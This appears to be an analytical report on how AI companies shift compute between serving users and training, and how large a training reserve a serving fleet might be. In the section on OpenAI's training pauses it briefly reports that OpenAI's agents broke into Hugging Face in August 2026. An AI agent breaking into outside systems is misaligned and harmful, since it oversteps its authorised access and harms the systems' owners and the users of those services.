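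The following week Altman published an order of priority for the next few months, which VentureBeat reported. Paying ChatGPT users came first and would get more total usage than before GPT-5. API customers came next, up to the capacity OpenAI had already allocated or promised them, which left room for about 30 per cent more API traffic. OpenAI also planned to roughly double its whole fleet within five months. VentureBeat pointed out that Altman gave no starting figure for either increase.

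VentureBeat's account of the list doesn't mention any machines taken from research. Some of the capacity for GPT-5 probably came from older models, which OpenAI at first withdrew from ChatGPT. Reusing that capacity only requires operators to load a different model on machines that already serve users.

A shortage can also delay a model's release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Will Spend 'Trillions' On Data Centres Despite AI Bubble*, Altman said that month that OpenAI had better models it could not offer because it lacked capacity. A developer can therefore keep its training clusters for training during a shortage by holding back a model that would take a lot of capacity to serve, which users would not notice.

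### Closing Sora

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a significant amount of compute while all the leading developers were short of it for both research and products. OpenAI's statement, in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), also mentioned growing demand for compute.

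Brockman was more explicit, telling Kantrowitz in April that OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two main priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He also said Sora's models belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, so OpenAI had to develop two separate kinds of model. Closing Sora may have made OpenAI's fleet slightly more interchangeable, since more of it now runs the same software.

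Most reports describe Sora's compute as moving from one kind of serving to another. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, it was to go to coding and business products built on a new model code-named Spud. But *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says OpenAI had reportedly begun diverting Sora's machines to run Spud before announcing Sora's closure. Spud was still unreleased, and Brockman described it in April as a new pre-trained base for reinforcement learning. "Running" it could have meant preparing it for customers, testing it or generating rollouts, so some of Sora's capacity may have gone from serving to research.

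None of these reports gives a GPU count, but two cost figures allow a very rough estimate. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts Sora's losses at about $1 million a day. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed in its accounts, they would pay for about 21,000 and 310,000 GPUs. The lower figure is a loss after revenue, so the actual cost was higher. But Sora's daily users had fallen to less than half their peak of about a million, which makes the upper figure hard to believe for March 2026. Sora probably used tens of thousands of GPUs.

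OpenAI announced Sora's closure abruptly but spread it over six months. Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026) reports that executives had debated Sora's future for some time, partly because it left other teams with less computing power. Yet a team from Disney, which had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, heard the news 30 minutes after a joint meeting about a Sora project. The app closed on 26 April, 33 days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The API's shutdown date was 24 September, six months after the announcement. OpenAI could move machines as usage fell, but it had to keep some running for customers who had built products on the API.

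### The dispute over research compute

Shortages also cause conflict within research. In *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, an early 2026 Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, ten current and former OpenAI employees said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, and those working on other kinds of model often had their requests refused or received too little to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January after the leadership reportedly rejected his requests for more compute and staff.

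Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed this. He said long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects started by the researchers themselves.

Both accounts could be true. If language-model research takes most of the research compute, an experimental team may get almost none, even though research as a whole uses more than ChatGPT. Chen's sentence covers investment as well as compute, and he didn't define "foundational" or give a percentage. Still, it is the closest thing to an official statement of how OpenAI divides its machines. If it is right, OpenAI's serving fleet was smaller than its research capacity, and converting the whole fleet to research would have less than doubled the compute available for research.

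Moving compute from one research team to another raises few of the hardware problems discussed so far, because both teams can often use the same clusters. Budgets are the main constraint. OpenAI reassessed its compute allocation quarterly in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). It had publicly promised a safety team 20 per cent of its secured compute, but half a dozen sources told Fortune that the team never received that share. A public commitment of compute is therefore weak evidence that any machines have moved. Under a quarterly budget, a researcher may wait three months for a machine that the scheduler could reassign in a minute, though executives will override the budget in an emergency, as they did for the image launch.

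### Usage limits

Demand outgrew supply across the industry in early 2026. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's API went from processing 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. Its API was available 98.95 per cent of the time over 90 days, so it was down for almost 23 hours. The usual standard for cloud services, 99.99 per cent, would allow 13 minutes of downtime over the same period.

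Anthropic responded by limiting use at busy times. In late March it changed subscribers' session limits and temporarily offered double usage outside peak hours. It also lowered the peak-time limits on Claude Code, its coding tool, for Pro and Max subscribers. Other companies rationed their services too. GitHub introduced new limits on its Copilot coding assistant on 10 April, and OpenAI began charging business customers per token for its coding tool Codex, instead of a flat price per message.

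A usage limit can free capacity faster than any of the transfers described so far because it is only a software setting. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 accelerators is fully busy at its peak, and the heaviest users generate 40 per cent of the traffic. A limit that halves those users' peak-hour traffic would cut total traffic by 20 per cent and free about 20,000 accelerators within minutes or hours, without moving any machines or reducing the number of subscribers.

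The limit's effect depends on why the company imposed it. In a shortage, other users' requests immediately take up the freed capacity, leaving none for researchers. If the heavy users return in the evening, the limit shifts demand to later hours, as DeepSeek's night-time discount does, and leaves fewer idle machines to lend overnight.

A developer that wanted machines for training could also start by lowering the limits. It would then let the best-connected groups of chips finish their requests and hand those groups to the training scheduler.

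### Colossus 1

The largest shift on record involves Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI built to train its Grok models. In May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would take all of the site's capacity from SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. Anthropic expected access to more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month", and said the capacity would directly benefit Claude Pro and Max subscribers.

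Colossus 1 has more than 500 times as many GPUs as DeepSeek's average nightly loan, which was equivalent to 410 GPUs running around the clock. According to Brockman, Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 may well have more than twice as many GPUs as that run, though many are probably slower. A cluster large enough for a frontier training run therefore went to serving.

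On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for most paid plans, ended the peak-hour reductions for Pro and Max subscribers and raised the API limits for its Opus models. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* lists the new API limits by customer tier:

| Tier | Input tokens per minute | Increase | Output tokens per minute | Increase |
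|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 → 500,000 | 16.7× | 8,000 → 80,000 | 10× |
| 2 | 450,000 → 2,000,000 | 4.4× | 90,000 → 200,000 | 2.2× |
| 3 | 800,000 → 5,000,000 | 6.3× | 160,000 → 400,000 | 2.5× |
| 4 | 2,000,000 → 10,000,000 | 5× | 400,000 → 800,000 | 2× |

Limits on input rose more than limits on output in every tier. This fits the earlier account that prefill takes less accelerator time per token than decode, although Anthropic may just have been responding to customers with long prompts. The limits are also maximums for each customer, so a fivefold increase doesn't mean Anthropic could serve five times as much traffic.

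The higher limits also don't prove that Colossus 1 was already serving Claude that day. Anthropic credited its other recent deals too, and it may have raised the limits because it knew more machines were coming. The announcement forecast the handover "within the month" but didn't describe the work involved. SpaceX would have had to clear out its own jobs, and Anthropic would have had to install its software, secure the machines and load its models. Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, which must have made this much easier.

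Anthropic didn't say why SpaceX could spare the site. The obvious explanation is that xAI had been building a newer and larger cluster nearby and could train there instead. Developers often use older training clusters to serve users later. If that happened here, the deal is little evidence of whether a developer would give up its best training cluster.

The deal may also have helped Anthropic's own training. Once Colossus 1 had taken over some of the traffic, Anthropic could have moved other machines from serving to research without reducing service. The announcement mentions only the benefit to users, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic did this.

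A finished site was attractive to Anthropic partly because its other agreements would take longer to supply capacity. Amazon was to provide nearly 1 gigawatt of new capacity by the end of 2026, and capacity from Google and Broadcom would begin to arrive in 2027.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused training again in September. These pauses are a useful natural test because when a developer that is short of compute stops a training job for reasons unrelated to hardware, the machines become available for other work.

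Suppose a pause idles 100,000 GPUs for two weeks. That is 33.6 million GPU-hours, about twelve times what DeepSeek used to train V3. At $2 an hour, that time would be worth $67 million, a strong incentive to find other work for the machines.

Brockman discussed the Hugging Face break-in at length with Stratechery in September but didn't say what the machines did during the August pause. OpenAI could have used them to serve customers, run other research or test the safety of its models. It could also have kept many of them ready to restart the paused work. Lending machines to serving is awkward during a pause of unknown length, because the company can't promise customers capacity it may want back next week.

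If OpenAI did move a lot of capacity to users, it didn't end the shortage. On 30 September, *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) still described compute as a constraint on the company. This is weak evidence against a large transfer, since demand may have grown by more than any temporary transfer could cover.

### Why so few moves towards training are public

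DeepSeek's nightly practice is the clearest published case of a large-model developer moving serving machines to research and training, though the scale was small. Some of Sora's machines may have been moved in the same way. In the other shifts described here, the capacity went to users or stayed within research. Published cases may be rare because companies don't want to move machines from serving to training, because it is technically hard, or because they do it without telling anyone.

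Companies' reluctance to move machines from serving to training clearly matters. The Decoder reports that the price of renting an Nvidia Blackwell GPU rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months in early 2026, and that the cloud company CoreWeave began requiring three-year contracts from smaller customers, up from one year. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said she spent much of her time looking for capacity that would be available soon. A company in that position has little reason to take machines away from paying customers. The shifts in this section also come mostly from surges and shortages in serving, when companies would be least likely to move machines to training.

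Technical difficulty is a weaker explanation. It may well keep companies from using serving fleets for large pre-training runs, but it can't explain why a company would never use them for rollouts.

Unreported moves are harder to measure but probably matter a great deal. Public reports would favour moves towards users even if moves in both directions were equally common. Millions of people notice the limits, and journalists ask about them, when OpenAI takes machines from research to serve images, but customers notice nothing when a company moves a few thousand lightly used GPUs overnight from serving to rollouts for training. Companies also like to announce higher limits, while few would want to tell customers that their service was slow because the machines were training the next model.

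Growth also reduces the need to move GPUs between serving and training. Suppose a developer has 100,000 GPUs for each and then doubles its fleet, as OpenAI planned to do in five months in 2025. If all the new GPUs go to training, training's share rises from 50 to 75 per cent without reassigning any serving GPUs. Microsoft's executives similarly described deciding where new GPUs would go when they arrived. For a company growing this fast, sending new GPUs to training is simpler than converting old ones, provided it can wait for the deliveries.

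The small number of public cases is therefore better evidence about companies' incentives and disclosure than about what the hardware can do. But these cases don't show whether machines taken from serving users could be used to expand a large pre-training run, because none of these companies has described doing this.

### How long each kind of shift takes

These times vary in reliability. Some are measurements from working systems, but the Colossus 1 figure is a company's forecast, and the network refit time is the rough estimate given earlier.

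| Time | What changes | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to a minute | A preemptible job leaves and a model already in the server's memory resumes | Back to serving | Ant Group's system restores a model in 3–4 seconds; Alibaba's jobs have up to 60 seconds to leave |
| 20–60 minutes | One machine moves between separate clusters | Either | Runway |
| Within a day | The operator changes usage limits | Frees or uses serving capacity | Anthropic's higher limits in May 2026 |
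| Overnight | Spare serving machines do other work until morning | Serving to research | DeepSeek |
| Days | Traffic surges and the company imposes emergency limits | Rations serving capacity | OpenAI's image launch; it also borrowed research machines, but over an unpublished period |
| About a month | A whole site changes hands, or a consumer app closes | Training to serving; serving to other work | Colossus 1 (forecast); the Sora app (33 days) |
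| Up to three months | Researchers wait for the next compute budget | Within research | OpenAI in 2024 |
| Weeks or months | Technicians fit a training network to serving machines | Serving to training | No recorded case |
| Five to six months | A fleet doubles, or an API closes after notice to customers | Depends on the company's priorities | OpenAI's plan of August 2025; the Sora API |

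## How large a training reserve a serving fleet would be

No company has described diverting machines from serving users to enlarge a big pre-training run. A serving fleet might still be a latent reserve that a developer could suddenly redirect to training. The increase would depend on the fleet's size relative to the largest training run and on how much of the fleet would be useful for training.

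### The argument for a reserve

A developer's serving fleet may be at least as large as the cluster that trained its biggest model, and much of it uses the same chips. If the developer found a much better training method, or learned that a rival had found one, it could restrict what users can do and load training software onto the serving machines. It could then start a run several times larger than any before it, without waiting for a new data centre. An estimate based on the company's largest run so far would therefore be too low, and AI could advance much faster than the past trend suggests.

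Writers on the speed of AI progress have made parts of this argument. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models a world in which the largest training run can quickly take up a bigger share of the world's chips once AI becomes valuable enough. In one branch of the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the US president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the trailing companies' compute to the leading developer. Neither argument depends specifically on serving fleets, and nobody appears to have published a detailed estimate of how much training compute those fleets would add.

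Developers may soon have a stronger motive to try, because a company that expects AI systems to help build better ones could value extra compute now much more than the same compute next year. In November 2026 Anthropic updated the filing for its stock-market listing to warn that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets using AI systems to help build better ones as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

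DeepSeek's serving fleet was large enough to train V3. The fleet peaked at 2,224 H800s in February 2025, and DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. If these were separate machines, combining them would have allowed a run about twice as large as V3's. But DeepSeek may have been serving users on the cluster that trained V3, in which case taking back every serving machine would have allowed a run only 9 per cent larger.

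### Why serving and training get similar amounts of compute

Such a reserve could exist only if companies devote a lot of compute to both serving and training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect that they do, based on Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one. A year of serving therefore took about as much arithmetic as training one model.

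Epoch argues that this happens because a developer can substitute training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. For example, it can train a smaller model on more text, so that each answer takes less compute. Or it can train less and have the model generate several answers and choose the best. As a rule of thumb, using ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of ten.

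Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If increasing training tenfold lets it cut inference tenfold, it can give users the same quality with 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. When training and inference trade off in this proportion, the total is lowest when the two amounts are equal.

More generally, let β be the number of factors of ten by which training has to grow to save α factors of ten in inference. The cheapest split is then

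training share = α / (α + β), inference share = β / (α + β).

For example, if using ten times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference by a factor of 100, training should get two-thirds of the total. One job should get ten times as much as the other only if a factor of ten in one saved ten factors of ten in the other, and Epoch finds no evidence of such a lopsided trade-off. It adds that the result could fail if developers run out of ways to trade one kind of compute for the other, and that developers can't predict demand perfectly.

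This argument is about total operations, but a reserve is a number of chips at one moment. A training run may last three months and serving a year, so training needs more chips to do the same number of operations. But serving usually has lower utilisation, which raises the number of chips it needs. If training reaches 40 per cent utilisation and serving 10 per cent (assumed figures), the two effects cancel, and equal operations need equal numbers of chips.

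The shares of compute spending that OpenAI and Anthropic devoted to inference are within the range that Epoch AI's argument allows, though neither company spent most of its compute budget on serving users. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research, so inference made up 31 per cent. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for training and research, which puts inference at 40 per cent.

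### The scale-up sum

Let T be the capacity in the developer's largest training run, S the serving fleet, and u the fraction of the serving fleet that would end up as useful training capacity. Then

scale-up factor = (T + uS) / T.

The fraction u is the product of four shares: the share of the fleet that the developer can take from users, the share of those machines that can train, the share of those that have a good enough network, and the share of their efficiency that the machines keep after they join the training run.

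As an illustration, suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. Fifty serve users, 10 are in the largest run and 40 do other research. The developer takes half of the serving fleet, 80 per cent of those machines can train, 60 per cent of these have a good enough network, and they keep 80 per cent of their efficiency. Then

u = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.19,

and the 50 serving units add only 9.6 useful ones. The run becomes about twice as large. If every serving machine were perfectly useful, it would become six times as large.

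Multiplying the shares assumes that the developer picks machines at random, which it would have no reason to do. In the illustration, 48 per cent of the fleet can train and has a good network. A developer that wants half of the fleet can take those machines first and leave the others to serve users. This gives it 24 well-suited units, worth 19 after the loss of efficiency, and raises the factor to 2.9. For the same reason, chips designed only for serving reduce the reserve by less than their share of the fleet. In practice, the best-connected machines might be serving a model that won't fit on the others, so a factor between 2 and 3 seems fair for these assumptions.

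The other 40 units are much easier to use. They already run research software, moving them wouldn't disrupt service to customers, and some of them probably belong to the same training cluster as the largest run. Moving all of them to the run would make it five times as large. If only half of that capacity proved useful, the run would be three times as large, about the same as from taking half of the serving fleet under the favourable assumption.

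### The sum with 2026 figures

The best figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's IPO filing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. At most 27 per cent of that went to serving customers and at most another 7 per cent to free access to Claude, which leaves at least 66 per cent for training, research and internal use.

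The filing doesn't give the size of the largest run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced released models took up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. They found 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that had just gone public. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

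The table applies these percentages to Anthropic's 66 units. The figures in the research pool column are upper limits because they are calculated as if every research machine joined the run and were fully useful.

| Assumed size of the largest run | Units in the run | Factor with u = 0.19 | Factor with u = 1 | Factor from the research pool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% of R&D | 6.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
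| 12.3% of R&D | 8.1 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| 22.6% of R&D | 14.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 9.6% of a year's R&D, all within three months | 25.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The last row is included because Denain and Wu measured spending over a year. If a developer spent 9.6 per cent of its annual budget on one three-month run, that run would occupy about 38 per cent of its research machines while it lasted, leaving far less capacity to add. The 9.6 per cent covers several models, so the true figure for the largest run probably lies between the first row and the last. All of these figures are shares of spending, and a dollar may buy more useful computation in one job than in another.

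Only two of the four shares in u have good evidence behind them. Averaged over the whole day, DeepSeek's night-time loan was 18 per cent of its peak serving fleet, and about 35 per cent of ByteDance's older cluster was idle, so taking half of a serving fleet means turning users away. The share that can train is probably 80 to 90 per cent, given the earlier estimate for specialised chips. Nobody publishes the share with a good network, and the efficiency depends on that network.

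The research pool is larger than the serving fleet in every row. OpenAI may be similar, since its chief research officer has said that research takes up the majority of its compute. Chips are presumably not the only limit on the largest training run, or developers would already have moved more of this pool into it. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its spending on research and development compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch's explanation is that scaling up the later stages of training would have taken more time, and strong market pressure discouraged OpenAI from waiting. A company that could fit a larger run in its own research clusters has little need to use chips from its serving fleet.

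### What a doubling buys

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth in compute for frontier language-model runs at four to five times a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If growth is fivefold, a scale-up by a factor f puts a developer ahead of the trend by

12 × ln f / ln 5 months.

Doubling a run is then worth about 5 months of growth, and making it six times larger is worth about 13. If growth is fourfold a year, the figures are 6 and 15.5 months.

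These figures are for extra machines that stay for the whole run. Suppose instead that the developer borrows them for only part of a 100-day run.

| Length of the surge | Extra compute, run twice as large | Months of trend | Extra compute, run six times as large | Months of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7% | 0.5 | 35% | 2.2 |
| 30 days | 30% | 2.0 | 150% | 6.8 |
| 100 days | 100% | 5.2 | 500% | 13.4 |

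A company could probably get away with a week of poor service, but at a factor of 2 it would gain only two weeks of progress. Large gains would require keeping service poor for months, and new machines would arrive in that time. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At its current rate, Anthropic might add nearly half as much compute again from new deliveries alone during a 100-day surge.

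So a reserve with a factor of 2 matters mostly to a developer for whom a few months are very valuable, as they could be in a close race or if AI-run research were speeding up quickly. It would matter much less in an ordinary product cycle.

### Larger batches and diminishing returns

The sum overstates the benefit of extra machines because it counts a doubling of machines as a doubling of training. A developer that doubles the number of copies of a model normally doubles the batch, the number of tokens that the model processes before each update. Larger batches help at first because averaging over more text makes the gradient less noisy. Past a point called the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate and more text adds little.

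A common model of this, which McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018, has two parts. If B is the batch size and B* the critical batch size, then

- the number of steps needed is proportional to 1 + B*/B;
- the number of tokens needed is proportional to 1 + B/B*.

At the critical batch size, doubling the batch cuts the number of steps by only a quarter and raises the number of tokens by half. If each step takes the same time, the run finishes 1.33 times as fast on twice as many chips. The table gives the speed-up from different starting points.

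| Batch before the surge | Speed-up from twice the chips | Speed-up from six times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the critical size | 1.8× | 4.1× |
| 50% | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| 100% | 1.3× | 1.7× |

A developer whose batch size is well below the critical size would therefore keep most of the benefit, but one already at that size would lose most of it, even if its machines worked perfectly.

It is hard to say where frontier runs lie. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical size depends mainly on the amount of text, and much less on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a formula based on their measurements:

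B* = 22.91 × D^0.47,

where D is the number of training tokens. For 15 trillion tokens, this gives a critical batch of about 36 million. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 63 million tokens per step, which is already well above that. Either the formula is too low for large models, which is quite possible since it comes from much smaller ones, or DeepSeek accepted some waste in return for a faster run. Both explanations should make a developer cautious about assuming that it can double its batch for free.

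The critical batch size rises slowly as training runs grow. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) predicts that it grows with roughly the sixth root of training compute when developers balance model size and the amount of training text efficiently, so six times as much compute would allow a batch only 35 per cent larger. By the formula above, twice as much text allows a batch 39 per cent larger.

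A developer could divide each copy of the model among more chips instead of enlarging the batch. Each chip would then do less arithmetic between exchanges of data, so the chips would need a faster network, which a serving fleet is likely to lack. Decoupled DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites, but adding learners also increases the amount of text processed between updates, and quality fell in one test when Google doubled the number of learners.

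### Text, plans and failures at a new scale

A larger run also needs enough training data. In the trillion-parameter illustration, the original 16,384 chips process 1.9 trillion tokens a day, so they would process 10 trillion in just over five days. Doubling the chips would halve that time. The developer could repeat some of the text, or generate more of it with the serving fleet before the surge, but it would have to prepare and test that material.

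The usual solution is a larger model, which does more arithmetic on each token. But a developer can't easily change a model's size halfway through training, so a surge that joins an existing run can mostly make it finish sooner or process more text. A new run needs a new plan, which can involve a lot of work. By Denain and Wu's figures, developers use several times as much compute on everything before and around the final runs as on the runs themselves. In an emergency, a developer could skip many of the tests this work includes, at the risk of wasting the surge. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warns investors that it can't guarantee any given run will succeed, and that runs can take weeks or months.

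Failures also become more frequent with more chips. If each chip fails once in 50,000 hours, as in the earlier illustration, a run on 100,000 chips has a failure every 30 minutes and a run on 200,000 has one every 15. If each failure sets the whole run back five minutes, the smaller run loses 17 per cent of its time and the larger one 33 per cent, so doubling the chips gives only 1.6 times as much training. Better software can shorten the interruptions, but OpenAI's Astra was the company's first model to train on more than 100,000 GPUs, and a surge would mean running its software at a scale the company had never tried.

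These losses multiply. A surge that doubles the useful chips might speed up a pre-training run by only a third or a half after the losses from larger batches and more failures. On the fivefold trend, that speedup equals two or three months of growth.

### The reply from reinforcement learning

The strongest counterargument is that a surge doesn't have to go into pre-training. It could go into generating rollouts, which most inference chips can do and which needs no fast network between groups of chips. Suppose the developer takes half of the serving fleet as before, but every chip taken can be used and keeps 90 per cent of its efficiency. Then u rises from 0.19 to 0.45, and the 50 serving units provide 22.5 useful units.

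If the largest run is a reinforcement-learning run on 10 units, it can then go 3.25 times as fast. The speedup is limited because the original cluster still has to update the weights. With rollouts at 73 per cent of the chip time, as in the earlier illustration, the run could go at most 3.7 times as fast. Taking the entire serving fleet would add almost nothing beyond that unless the developer also enlarged the cluster that does the updates, so the factor of 6 for a perfect fleet is out of reach in this case.

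Reinforcement learning is also only part of making a model. If pre-training and reinforcement learning each take half of the time, making pre-training twice as fast and reinforcement learning 3.25 times as fast makes the whole process about 2.5 times as fast. If the surge speeds up only reinforcement learning, the whole process becomes about 1.5 times as fast. In published experiments, adding rollout machines helped less than assumed here, and there might also be too few sandboxes for the model's tools during a sudden surge.

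Even with these limits, this is the most plausible use of the reserve. It needs no new network, it can start with a small part of the fleet, and the developer can return machines to serving users within minutes if something goes wrong. According to Epoch AI, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their rate of growth in reinforcement learning for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure. Using serving machines could delay that point a little.

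But the more a developer routinely uses idle serving machines for training, the smaller its reserve is likely to be. A developer that already generates rollouts on every idle serving machine has included that capacity in its normal training. Anthropic says it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. If that describes its daily practice, it could suddenly expand training only by taking serving machines away from users.

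### Lost revenue

Taking those machines is expensive. Rijo gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16,956 million, or $184 million a day. If revenue fell in proportion to the machines taken, taking half the serving fleet would cost $92 million a day, or $9.2 billion over 100 days.

The machines cost far less than the revenue they bring in. Epoch puts Anthropic's compute spending that quarter at nearly $10 billion. If 34 per cent of it went on outside users, as in the first half of the year, half of the serving fleet cost about $18 million a day, and each dollar of serving compute brought in about five dollars of revenue. Anthropic would therefore do better to rent machines elsewhere, even at three or four times its usual price, than to take them from customers. Rijo reports that it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments during the quarter, at significantly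 higher prices than under its long contracts.

A developer would need to train on its own serving fleet only if it couldn't rent enough machines, which is quite possible during a shortage, or couldn't wait for them. It could also reduce the cost by choosing which users lose service. Free users accounted for up to a fifth of Anthropic's serving compute in the first half of 2026, and cutting them off would not immediately reduce revenue. If a developer took that fifth from its most suitable machines, the first row of the earlier table would still show a factor of about 1.9.

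Anthropic could afford the direct loss of $9.2 billion. At the end of June it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, thezvi reports, so the loss would be about 7 per cent of the total. Losing customers for good would be worse. Customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic's compute bills are fixed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Those bills come to $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, or $194 million a day (Observer, 2026, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*). That is slightly more than the company earned per day in the third quarter. Its growth is already slowing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so sending half of its customers to a competitor could make those payments hard to meet later.

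### Contracts and owners

The reported terms of Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon don't prevent it from training on the machines they supply. Tom's Hardware reports that the company owes both suppliers minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, which gives it a reason to keep the machines busy.

A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic may lose some of its most suitable machines. Its serving capacity from SpaceX includes Colossus 1, which probably has one of the better networks in the fleet because xAI built it as a training cluster. But either side can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. A 100-day surge on those machines could outlast the contract, and their owner develops competing models.

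OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, according to Epoch's study of frontier compute. A renter can change what runs on a machine but needs the owner's cooperation to change the switches and fibre. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with the company. They may not hurry to help Anthropic train a much better model, especially if their own customers lose access to Claude in the meantime.

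A developer doesn't control all the capacity that serves its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch estimates that counting those machines would raise OpenAI's compute by about 25 per cent, with 50 per cent as an upper limit. OpenAI cannot order Microsoft to free them for training, and it has received no share of the revenue from them since April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. In the illustration with 100 units, these machines would add 25 units of serving to OpenAI's 50. An estimate of the fleet based on everyone who uses OpenAI's models would therefore overstate the reserve by half.

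### A state that can give orders

A government could remove several of these obstacles. If the law gave it the powers, it could compensate developers for lost revenue, override contracts and require cloud companies to cooperate. Most importantly, it could combine the machines of companies that would not otherwise share them.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 GPUs, Anthropic probably over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. It puts Google DeepMind at slightly under half of Google's total, or between 1 million and 2.5 million. Meta's AI lab may have had about a million. Together the five labs had roughly 6 million, which is three and a half times what OpenAI had but less than half of all the AI compute in the world.

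Suppose a state pooled the machines of all five companies, each divided as in the illustration. If OpenAI has 100 units, the pool has 350, of which 175 serve users. The other 175 include the 10 in OpenAI's original run. After losses to weak networks and lower efficiency at the same rates as before, the remaining 165 provide 79 useful units. The serving fleets, with u at 0.19, provide another 34. With the original 10 included, the run could be about 12 times as large as OpenAI's, which equals 19 months of growth on the fivefold trend.

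Without the serving fleets, the factor would be about 9 and the gain 16 months. Taking half of everyone's serving capacity would add less than three months, so the state would get most of the benefit by merging the companies' research clusters, without reducing the public's access to AI.

Even the factor of 9 is probably too high for a sudden project. The five companies use different chips (Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium) and different training software, and no fast fibre connects their sites. Low-communication training could link some of the sites, but in its published tests Google mixed only two generations of its own chips and trained small models. Engineers from rival companies would also have to agree on one model and one codebase. For the first few months, a government might get more from the pool by giving each company's cluster a separate part of the work, such as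 rollouts or experiments, than by attempting a single giant training run.

A state can sustain a surge longer than a company can. A company would lose customers and money every day its machines were diverted from serving, so it would want them back within weeks. A government that believed national security was at stake might keep them on training for the months a large run needs. It would still face pressure from the businesses and public services that depend on the same models.

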